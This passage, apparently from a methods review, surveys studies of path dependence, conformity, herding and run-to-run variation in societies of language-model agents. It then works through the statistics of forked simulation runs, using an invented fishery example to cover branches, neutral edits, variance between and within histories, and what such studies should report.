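The opposite happens if one undecided agent settles a vote on the quota in round 20 and the agents never reopen the matter. The society is then path dependent, but after the vote even a large disturbance does not change the quota.

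### Committees that drift apart

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) measured sensitivity in committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, each offered three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and divided its preference among the options, for example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

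For the main test, the researchers ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B on a single chip they controlled and always took the highest-scoring token. Exact reruns produced identical records. They then prepared 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten AI rewordings, and nine versions that changed only the formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

To follow the committees over time, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each run and measured how far apart the runs were:

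$$D(t) = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left\|\bar p_t^{(i)} - \bar p_t^{(j)}\right\|$$

Here *R* is the number of runs, $\bar p_t^{(i)}$ is the committee's average preference in run *i* at round *t*, and the bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. Two committees at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) are about 0.14 apart. The growth rate λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of *D*(*t*) over rounds 3 to 20. If the growth is exponential, the distance doubles every

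$$\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

rounds.

The rate was positive in nearly all of the 12 scenarios, and the rewordings often changed the final decision. Shimao and colleagues score this fragility as one minus the share of versions that led to the most common decision. A score of 0.60 would mean the most common decision came up in 8 of the 20 versions. The four most fragile scenarios were about health, income, speech and climate.

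Some of this variation exists before any discussion, because even a single reply can depend on wording. When the agents judged the scenarios once, independently, rewording often but not always changed the decision less than it did after 20 rounds of discussion. This is good evidence that discussion enlarges differences. But the agents reread the scenario in every round, so rewording it changes their prompts throughout the discussion as well as at the start.

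### Growth rates at temperature 0

Shimao and colleagues also ran committees through commercial APIs at a temperature of 0. They repeated the same prompts about 20 times for each type of committee, and the reruns did not match. The table gives the rates for one health scenario. In the committees with roles, one agent chaired and the others spoke for welfare, rights, equity and security.

| Committee | λ per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
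|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Several models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |
| Several models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |

The doubling time of 31 rounds is longer than the whole discussion, so it is an extrapolation. The growth also can't stay exponential, because two committees can be at most $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart on this measure.

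The rate λ can be positive even if the agents do not amplify differences. If two committees started together and then took small, unrelated random steps, the distance between them would grow roughly with the square root of time, and a line fitted over the same rounds would give a λ of about 0.05. Only the committee with several models and no roles clearly exceeded that. On commercial servers, new small differences can also enter in every round, and Shimao and colleagues treat these reruns as weaker evidence of amplification than the local experiment.

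Bjarnason and colleagues found that a single agent can also vary between runs at temperature 0. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that a coding agent run twice on 980 tasks succeeded in one run and failed in the other on 113 of them, or 11.5 percent. With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks. Differences between reruns of a society therefore do not by themselves show that interaction caused them.

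The researchers then tested what carries differences forward. Each agent normally read a window of 15 earlier arguments. Cutting the window to three lowered λ in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered λ in both scenarios tested. Removing the chair's role also lowered λ in all five scenarios tested, most clearly in two. With either change, committees still drifted apart in some cases.

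Mathematical chaos concerns how arbitrarily small differences develop over unlimited time. Shimao and colleagues call λ a practical index of instability and do not claim to prove that the committees are chaotic.

### Changing one token

In a follow-up experiment, *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had the same kind of committee discuss how to pay for universal health care. They avoided the problem of the lasting rewording by slightly changing the model's internal calculations only once, while it was generating one token. They then checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

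A small change altered the text in 604 of 5,120 tests at tokens where the two best candidates had similar scores, and in none of 2,560 tests at tokens where one candidate scored clearly higher. Changes that pushed the scores closer together altered the text in 43.3 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for changes of the same size in the opposite direction.

The researchers then forked the discussion. They rebuilt the committee's state just before one agent's turn, made the change, added the altered message to the record and let the committee continue to round 20. Sixteen unchanged continuations matched the original exactly. In 15 continuations with altered text, the wording stayed different to the end. Only four of these later showed a change in the agents' preferences or the decision, and three of those ended with a different decision.

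One altered message was enough to reverse a decision, but in most of these branches the committee reached the same decision in different words. The researchers chose branches in which the text had already changed, so three in 15 is not an estimate of how often decisions reverse in practice. They did not compare the committees with single agents, and they do not claim that groups are more sensitive.

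### When interaction enlarges a difference

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described the same character to a model in two formats, one plain and one more descriptive, and ran 30 games of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with each. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the plain format and 23.0 percent with the descriptive one.

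Against four fixed computer strategies, the average effect of the format was only 27.1 points. Interaction between models also enlarged the effect by 46.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 28.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 8.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Part of the reason may be that three of the four fixed strategies ignore what the other player does. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Another language model, by contrast, may respond to a defection by defecting, and so make the first player less cooperative too.

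How much a small change affects a model can depend on the society it is in. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation varied by up to 77.7 points with the format of its character description. But in a simulated social network of 100 agents, changing the format had almost no effect on how much Haiku agents interacted mainly with others who held similar views.

### Conformity and tipping points

A simple model explains how a society can have two lasting outcomes. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, the software showed one agent the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

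Let *m* be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

where β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

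Suppose 50 agents in a larger fishery follow this rule when they decide whether to support a quota, with β = 2 and a slight bias of *h* = 0.1 in favour. An agent that sees an even split supports the quota about 60 percent of the time. The outcome depends on how many supporters there are already:

| Current supporters | Share of the group | Chance that the next agent asked supports the quota | Likely direction |
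|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 50 | 36% | 33% | Support falls |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 40% | No clear direction |
| 22 of 50 | 44% | 48% | Support rises |

Twenty supporters is the tipping point. Above it, support tends to climb to about 49 agents, and below it, support tends to fall to about two. Chance can push a nearby group across the tipping point, so some unchanged branches that start with 20 supporters will end with high support and others with low support. Almost all branches that start with 45 supporters will keep the quota. Their agreement shows that the society has settled, but an independent history might have settled against the quota.

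Two lasting outcomes can exist only if β is greater than 1 and the bias, ignoring its sign, is smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{\beta}}$$

With β = 2 this limit is about 0.27. If the agents' bias towards the quota were stronger than that, they would adopt it from any starting point.

In the experiments, which had 25 runs from each of seven starting splits, some societies always ended with the same opinion and others could end with either. When Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly divided groups always moved towards the first. When 40 of the 50 agents began with the second opinion, some runs ended on each side, and when 45 did, virtually all runs ended with the second. When the same model chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every run ended with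 renewable energy, whatever the starting split. Llama 3.1 8B had only one outcome even for the first pair.

More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs met the condition for two lasting outcomes with Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 percent did with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with about 95 percent of agents on the side opposite the model's bias. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed on that side from those that moved to the side the model favored.

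The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. Thirty-five such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite opinion on gender, and the group kept that opinion after they were removed. On energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. A group's past can therefore affect it even if no agent remembers it, because the past determines which opinions the agents see now. A checkpoint that records everyone's current opinion captures all of that influence.

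*Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the tipping point, the number of committed agents needed to replace one shared convention with another, also depends on which convention the population already uses. This number could vary substantially from run to run in small populations but settled at a stable value in large ones.

### Parallel worlds

Sociologists tested path dependence in people long before they had language models. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created an online music market, later known as the Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could download unknown songs. In each of two experiments, they placed each participant in one of nine separate worlds, all with the same 48 songs. Participants in eight of the worlds could see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each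 song, while the ninth world hid this information.

These worlds are independent histories that start from the same conditions. Visible download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, especially when the website listed songs by popularity. If quality alone had decided success, the same songs would have become hits in every world. According to the paper's abstract, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

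In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' displayed popularity (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008). For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted the design for 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model had one world of 1,440 agents that saw no recommendation counts and 16 worlds of 720 agents each that did. Eight of the 16 worlds showed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

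They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds:

$$U = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\left[\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}|p_j(i)-p_k(i)|\right]$$

Here $p_j(i)$ is song *i*'s share in world *j*, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. *U* was close to zero when agents could not see counts, so two large groups of independent agents recommended nearly the same songs. It rose for every model when agents could see the counts. This comparison isolates the effect of interaction better than most, because the agents, songs and instructions were otherwise the same.

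A song's share among the first 30 agents predicted its later share better than its popularity among independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when titles appeared in random order, and for all 13 when popular songs came first. Models that reason before answering were about half as unpredictable as the others. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce the unpredictability of the models without reasoning.

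Hashemi and colleagues also tested for self-correction, in which later choices move back towards the independent ranking. This happened in 15 of 16 human worlds. The direction varied among the models, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The difference between humans and models may partly reflect the task, because people listened to songs while the agents read lyrics. The agents might also have corrected themselves in worlds with more than 720 members.

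### Cooperation that succeeds in some runs

Early generosity may have a similar effect in games of cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. In each round, half the agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipients got twice the amount given. After 12 rounds, the six most successful agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

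In three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents developed cooperation. Average donations in the first generation were 50, 53 and 54 percent in those runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need to start above some threshold of generosity. This is only a hypothesis, because even if first donations had no influence, the two failures would have been the two least generous runs one time in ten. A run cost about $10, so fifty more would have cost roughly $510. With GPT-4o, resources declined slightly across generations in all five runs.

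Liu and colleagues found that long memory sometimes made repeated runs less alike. In the Public Goods Game, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 82.6 percent of the time when it could read two past rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between runs. When it could read 80, average cooperation fell to 45.8 percent and the standard deviation rose to 24.0 points. The researchers suggest that long memory amplifies chance events early in a game.

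This pattern did not always hold. For GPT-OSS-120B in the same game, the standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 0.5 points as nearly all cooperation disappeared. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder's runs varied most with five visible rounds, when cooperation averaged 50.2 percent with a standard deviation of 36.9 points. With 80 visible rounds, the runs were almost identical, averaging 8.0 percent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Runs may differ most when both cooperation and collapse are still likely. But each of these figures comes from only three runs, so one unusual run could produce much of the spread.

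The evidence for two separate outcomes is clearer for the version of Mistral-7B that Liu and colleagues trained to look ahead. When it could read 5, 20 or 40 past rounds of the Traveler's Dilemma, one or two of eight runs collapsed into defection and the others remained cooperative. With 20 visible rounds, average cooperation was 74.4 percent with a standard deviation of 45.2. These figures fit six runs with almost constant cooperation and two with almost none, so probably no run had a cooperation rate near the average.

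### Different details, similar endings

Other societies reach much the same state each time they are run. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a 50-agent world from identical starting conditions. The agents had no assigned goals and chose whom to contact on three simulated social platforms. In all ten runs, they first contacted many others and later talked mainly within a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 met the researchers' standard for stability across runs.

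It was harder to predict which agents would form these pairs. Some pairs recurred across worlds more often than chance would explain, even after the researchers allowed for some agents being more sociable. But this held only in the main configuration, not when they changed the model, the set of characters or the platforms. A researcher could therefore use an earlier run to predict the general shape of the network much better than whether two particular agents would become close.

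An agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its history even when the overall network looks similar in every run. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents the accumulated memories of others, the recipients' measured behaviour moved about 60 percent of the way towards the donors'. Swapping the agents' character descriptions had a slightly smaller effect.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents talked for 1,000 rounds without a set topic. Across 15 runs, three with each of five models, the agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their text stayed close to where it began. Independent runs also stayed close to one another in meaning. A single model that kept responding to its own text became stable in a similar way, so this stability may not require interaction.

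A society can also reach the same poor result in different ways. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for social dilemmas as computer programs. Some strategies were selfish and others aimed to benefit the group. In a simulated population of 512 users, less successful users tended to copy more successful ones. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time.

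When users played in groups of 64, selfish strategies dominated in all three games. In a game about a shared resource, average welfare was 15 percent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. Across 100 runs, the standard error was below half a percentage point, which implies a standard deviation below 5 points. But the share of users with selfish strategies written by Claude had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Welfare was therefore similar across runs even though the mix of models that wrote the strategies varied widely. The strategies were fixed programs, so these results may not carry over to agents that call a model in every round.

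Some reports of stability are based on very few runs. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) simulates changes in public attitudes with three runs per case and finds that the differences between runs are small compared with the changes in attitudes. If one run in five ended differently, a set of three would include no such run about half the time.

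## How many histories and branches a claim needs

Lee et al. and Zhang et al. both attribute any difference between branches with a shared past to the intervention alone, but chance can also make branches differ. In Zhang et al.'s Chicago study, for example, the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some households would probably have moved differently in two branches even without an intervention.

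When a simulator has no randomness and a researcher changes one thing in one of two copies, that change explains every later difference. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulator of this kind, which continues from a restored snapshot in exactly the same way every time. A society on a deterministic server with fixed random draws comes close to this, but a single pair of copies would show the effect of the change for only one set of draws.

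### What one pair of branches can show

Suppose that unchanged branches from round 150 of one fishery end with stocks that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A researcher runs one branch with a warning, which ends with 42 percent of the original stock, and one without, which ends with 32 percent. The difference between two independent branches has a standard deviation of about 14 points, because their variances add. If the final stocks roughly follow a normal distribution, two unchanged branches would differ by 10 points or more 48 percent of the time, so this pair is almost no evidence that the warning worked.

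With 20 branches of each kind, the standard error of the difference falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.01}{20}} \approx 0.032$$

Chance alone would then produce a gap of 10 points only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Gonuguntla paired every switch to another model with a control branch that kept the original model, all at a temperature of 0. The study measured how much the agent's later commands differed from those of the parent run, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). For forks early in the task, the averages were:

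| Switch | Control branches | Switched branches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger model | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Larger to smaller model | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Most of the change in the first row also happened in the control branches, where the model stayed the same. Without those branches, the two switches would appear to have had nearly the same effect. The scale ends at 1, so the first difference could not have exceeded 0.33 and may understate the switch's effect.

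A task can also succeed in one run and fail in another. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, studied a simulated robot arm whose control program chooses its movements partly at random. They ran each scene three times without changing anything. Across four tasks, 39 to 60 percent of scenes had both successes and failures. When they fixed the program's random draws in 100 scenes from one task, all three runs of each scene had the same outcome.

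They were testing software that takes over briefly when the arm stalls. In a hammering task, 63.5 percent of the runs that had failed succeeded with this software, but 43.2 percent also succeeded in a plain rerun. The reruns did not make the robot any better, because they also turned 36.8 percent of the successes into failures. Since 54 percent of the original runs had succeeded, the gains and losses cancelled out:

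$$0.432 \times 0.46 \approx 0.368 \times 0.54 \approx 0.199$$

The software actually raised the overall success rate by 13.5 percentage points. A researcher who forks a fishery because it collapsed has the same problem, since some branches will survive even without a warning.

In some environments a single branch is usually enough to choose between two actions. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compares different actions taken from the same point in text-based household and science tasks. Repeating each action five times changed which one looked best in 4.2 percent of the situations tested in one environment and 8.3 percent in the other, mostly where the actions were nearly tied. A researcher has to repeat some branches to find out whether a society is this predictable.

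### Neutral edits as a second control

Unchanged branches show how much outcomes vary by chance. But a warning also adds text to every agent's prompt, and the agents might respond to any new announcement, whatever it says. A neutral edit tests this by changing the text without changing the relevant information.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used paraphrases as a baseline. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1 percent of the time when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The model was about as sensitive to harmless rewording as to gender, so the first figure alone could overstate the effect of gender.

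Yang and colleagues then re-examined a study in which two Llama models decided what care patients needed. The original researchers had swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more hesitant, or made it more colourful. Yang and colleagues compared these edits with paraphrases that aimed to change a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed that an edit had a larger effect than a paraphrase, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller model.

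Comparing the edits with repeated runs of the original prompt was a much less strict test than comparing them with paraphrases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random sampling would explain, but 12 of those 14 did not pass the comparison with paraphrases.

The size of a neutral edit also matters. On one question, the smaller model changed its answer 6 percent of the time when paraphrasing altered 5 percent of the text, and 14 percent of the time when it altered 60 percent. A long warning should therefore be compared with an equally long neutral announcement.

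With only 100 patient descriptions, the tests could miss small effects. The control may also be too strict, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning. But the method found an effect in a test with 4,472 short biographies. Changing a person's gender to female made a model less likely to identify them as a professor and more likely to identify them as a nurse, and this effect clearly exceeded that of paraphrasing.

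In the fishery, a third group of branches could receive an announcement about the harbour office's opening hours, with the same length, sender and timing as the warning. Comparing these branches with those that received the warning shows the effect of what the warning says. Comparing them with the branches that received no announcement shows the effect of receiving any message. That effect could be large, since Ye and colleagues changed cooperation by 75 percentage points by formatting a character description differently. Using several wordings of each announcement reduces the risk that the result depends on one phrase.

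The purpose of the controls also depends on the outcome being measured. The share of changed answers is above zero whenever the model's replies vary, even if the edit has no effect, so it means little without a comparison. The difference in average fish stock can be positive or negative, and chance pushes it equally in both directions. Neutral edits are still useful here, because an irrelevant announcement could make the agents consistently more or less careful.

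### Why a hundred branches can be worth one run

A researcher can apply all these controls to a single parent run, but the result describes only what happens after that one history. Estimating the average final stock of fisheries in general requires several parent runs.

Suppose there are *m* independent parent runs with *k* unchanged branches each. The final stock in branch *j* of parent *i* is

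$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average over all histories, $a_i$ is how much better or worse parent *i*'s branches do on average, and $b_{ij}$ is the chance variation in one branch. *A* is the variance of $a_i$ (between histories), and *B* is the variance of $b_{ij}$ (within one history).

When the researcher averages all the branches, the chance variation shrinks with the total number of branches, *mk*. But all *k* branches of a parent have the same $a_i$, so that part shrinks only with the number of parents. The variance of the overall average is therefore

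$$V = \frac{A}{m} + \frac{B}{mk}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* = 0.04 and *B* = 0.01. The standard deviation is then 20 percentage points for expected outcomes across histories and 10 points across branches of the same history.

| Design | Rounds | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parent, 100 branches from round 150 | 5,150 | 0.0401 | 0.20 |
| 20 full runs | 4,000 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

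The 20 full runs give a standard error only a quarter as large and need fewer rounds. A single full run has a variance of *A* + *B* = 0.05, so the hundred branches are worth

$$\frac{0.05}{0.0401} \approx 1.25$$

independent runs.

This problem is not visible in the branches themselves. A researcher who treated the hundred branches as independent runs would calculate a standard error of about 0.01 and report a margin of error of 2 percentage points, when the correct margin for fisheries in general is 39 points.

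*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that attempt each of a set of programming problems several times. It expresses the similarity of repeated runs as the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

In the fishery, ρ is 0.8. Treating *k* branches of one parent as independent understates the variance of their mean by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, which is about 80 for a hundred branches. Adding branches from the same parent can remove at most a share 1 − ρ of a single run's variance, which is 20 percent here.

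With these figures, the best design for estimating the average stock is one ending per history. A second branch from each parent would be worth running only if *B* were more than two thirds of *A*. The fork point also matters, because an earlier fork leaves more of the outcome undecided. This lowers *A* and raises *B* by the same amount, but each branch then takes more rounds.

### Why forking works better for the effect of a change

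The calculation is very different for the effect of a warning. If the researcher runs branches from each parent both with and without the warning, the two groups have the same past. A parent with plenty of fish at round 150 raises the final stock in both groups, and this advantage cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's.

What remains between histories is variation in the effect itself. The warning might help a lot in a society that already has a quota and very little in one where the agents are quarrelling. Let *C* be the variance of this effect between histories. With *k* pairs of branches from each of *m* parents, the estimated average effect has a variance of

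$$\frac{C}{m} + \frac{2B}{mk}$$

The formula includes the 2 because each pair contains two branches, each with its own chance variation. It assumes that both groups have the same *B* and that their random draws are independent. Coupling the draws can reduce the second term but not the first.

Suppose *C* = 0.0025, so that the effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between histories. Each parent takes 150 rounds up to the fork, and each pair of branches takes another 100. The best *k* gives the smallest variance for a fixed number of rounds, so it minimises

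$$\left(C + \frac{2B}{k}\right)(150 + 100k)$$

The minimum is at

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2B \times 150}{C \times 100}} = \sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$$

In practice, three and four pairs per parent are equally good. The table compares several designs that each take about 4,500 rounds:

| Design | Rounds | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 full runs with the warning, 11 without | 4,400 | 9.5 points |
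| 1 parent, 43 pairs | 4,450 | 5.4 points |
| 4 parents, 10 pairs each | 4,600 | 3.4 points |
| 10 parents, 3 pairs each | 4,500 | 3.0 points |
| 18 parents, 1 pair each | 4,500 | 3.5 points |

One to ten pairs per parent works fairly well here. Using a single parent is much worse, because adding pairs cannot bring the standard error below 5 points. A single parent is still better than separate full runs, in which differences between histories do not cancel out.

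Small effects still require a large study. To have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 points, the researcher would need about 30 parents with three pairs each, or 13,500 rounds, compared with about 125,000 rounds for separate full runs. Halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of 2 points in a coding agent's success rate takes about nine runs of a 500-task test, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

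If the warning's effect depended heavily on the history, it would be better to add parents than pairs. With *C* = 0.04 and the other figures unchanged, the best choice would be one pair per parent. *C* also helps estimate how often the warning would do harm. For example, if the warning raised the final stock by 8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between histories, it would lower the stock in about one history in twenty.

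### Estimating the variances first

A researcher can estimate these variances in a small pilot study, for example with five parents and four unchanged branches each. The variance among branches of the same parent, averaged over the five parents, estimates *B*. The variance of the five parent averages slightly overestimates *A*, because each average still contains some chance variation, so the researcher subtracts *B*/4. If the parent averages have variance 0.0425 and *B* is 0.01, then *A* is about 0.04. To estimate *C*, the researcher runs pairs, takes the variance of the parents' average effects and subtracts 2*B*/*k*.

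Five parents give only a rough estimate of the variance of the parent averages. If those averages follow a normal distribution, the true variance could be from about a third of the measured value to eight times that value.

In other kinds of experiment, differences between repeated runs can account for much of the variation in results. *Business Arena* (2026) compared agents in a simulated marketplace, using ten runs per model. Differences between models accounted for 64.8 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35.2 percent. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse the same financial data repeatedly. For three models, two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12, 15 and 20 percent of the time. Neither study compares parent runs of a society, so these figures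 cannot replace a pilot.

*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) proposes adding simulation runs until the estimated variance stops changing, and measuring the variance of a difference directly when a study is about that difference. In a forked study, the added runs have to include new parents, because the variance among branches of one fishery would settle near 0.01 and leave out the variance of 0.04 between histories.

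### Counting societies instead of agents

A hundred branches with ten agents each produce a thousand individual records, but these are not a thousand independent observations. All ten agents in a branch fish from the same lake and read one another's messages. For the final stock they provide just one number. Their catches differ, but if the catches within a society had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, ten agents would be worth

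$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 2.7$$

independent ones.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether interaction changes identical agents. They created groups of eight copies of a model, gave each copy one of two private briefings, and had the copies discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. The agents answered a short personality questionnaire before and after. Their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per trait, on the questionnaire's rating scale, than those of agents who had the same briefings but no discussion. A second budget scenario gave nearly the same result.

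Much of this shift may have come from writing a lot of text rather than from talking to others. Agents that wrote alone for as many turns showed about three quarters of the shift, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also measured how far answers moved, which differs from how closely the agents in a group resembled one another. The main reason to count each group once is that every agent's input depends on what the others wrote. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also counts each group once in a collection of 30 simulated social experiments.

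The number of agents in a simulation can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' Chicago study has 19,235 simulated households, but one call to the model produces the answer for a group of similar households in the same neighbourhood. The researchers calculated their margins of error from five runs with different starting conditions, which is a much better measure of how much they know.

Each branch counts as an observation when the claim is about what follows from one particular state, but a claim about fisheries in general has only one observation per parent. The simplest way to test the general claim is to calculate the average difference between each parent's warned and unchanged branches, then analyse those averages. Gonuguntla and, separately, Akewar and Ranjan use the same principle in their studies of coding agents. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly draw random samples of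 whole tasks, keeping all of a task's branches together.

Very small studies cannot give strong evidence under this rule. One common test asks how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With three societies in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/20 = 0.10. Four societies in each group can reach 0.03. In a forked study, the equivalent test randomly reverses the sign of each parent's effect. With *m* parents, the smallest possible value is

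$$\frac{2}{2^m}$$

which falls below 0.05 only when there are at least six parents.

### What a study should report

Some researchers already treat variation between histories as part of the result. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times and compared the runs with 30 separate periods of activity on a real forum. A forked study should report:

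- whether the claim concerns one saved state or histories in general
- how the researchers chose the parents, the fork point and the outcome, and whether they did so before seeing the results
- the number of parents, the number of branches per parent, and any runs they left out
- the results of the unchanged branches and the neutral edits
- the effect in each parent, as well as the average
- the variance between histories and within them
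- a margin of error that treats each parent as one observation if the claim is general.

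## What forked runs show about long-run dispositions

A forked study with enough parents might show that a warning at round 150 raises the final fish stock by 5 percentage points. Researchers often want to know something broader, such as whether agents built on a particular model tend to look after a shared resource. Such a tendency is a disposition if it is stable across a stated range of situations and histories.

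A claim about a long-run disposition is incomplete without the range of conditions it covers. "These agents conserve fish" may be true when the lake starts full but false when it starts half empty. To be testable, the claim has to specify the model, the starting conditions, the length of the run, how much of the past each agent can read, and what counts as conserving.

### Whose disposition it is

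A disposition can belong to a model, an agent or a society. A model's disposition should appear across many memories and roles. An agent is a model together with its instructions and memories, so its disposition can change as memories accumulate. A society's disposition belongs to the whole group, together with its environment and whatever its members have agreed.

A tendency at one level may be absent at another. In Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated far more often with a short visible history than with a long one, so neither rate describes the model in general. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, some groups kept an opinion despite their model's bias against it, although no agent remembered how the group had come to hold it. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of April 2026* summarises a study in which organisations of AI agents did better on business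 goals than single agents of the same model, but worse on ethics.

Forks can help to find the right level. If agent 7 keeps breaking the quota, a researcher can restore round 150 several times and make a different change each time:

- give agent 7's memories to an agent that runs on another model
- keep agent 7's model but clear its memories
- move agent 7, with its memories, into a different society.

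If the other model also breaks the quota once it has agent 7's memories, the memories probably matter more than the model. If agent 7 keeps to the quota in a different society, the cause probably lies with the other agents or the state of the lake. Often there will be more than one cause, as in Alisch and colleagues' experiments, where memories and character descriptions both mattered.

### One state and the average over states

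Let *Y* be an outcome, such as a collapse by round 200. Let *s* be the full state at the fork and *d* the change made there, which may be no change at all. Branches from one checkpoint estimate

$$P(Y \mid s, d)$$

A society's disposition concerns the average of this quantity over the states that would actually arise:

$$\bar P(Y \mid d) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,P(Y \mid s, d)$$

Here π(*s*) is the share of histories that are in state *s* at the fork round. The two quantities can be far apart, as these invented figures for unchanged branches show:

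| Situation at round 150 | Share of histories | Chance of collapse by round 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Quota in force | 70% | 5% |
| No quota, no quarrel | 20% | 40% |
| Open quarrel | 10% | 90% |

The average chance of collapse is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 20.5 percent. A researcher who forks a quarrelling fishery will estimate the chance at about 90 percent, and running a thousand more branches from the same checkpoint will not bring that estimate closer to the average.

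The share of histories that reach a given situation depends on the agents' own behaviour, which complicates comparisons between models. Suppose agents on model A quarrel in 5 percent of histories and agents on model B quarrel in 50 percent. After a quarrel, A's fisheries collapse 90 percent of the time and B's 60 percent. Without a quarrel, the fisheries collapse 5 percent of the time under either model. A test that starts from a quarrel makes A look worse, but over whole histories A's fisheries collapse about 9 percent of the time and B's about 33 percent.

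In some of the repeated cooperation games, some societies nearly always cooperate and others hardly ever do. An average alone doesn't show such a split, so a claim about a disposition should include the spread across histories.

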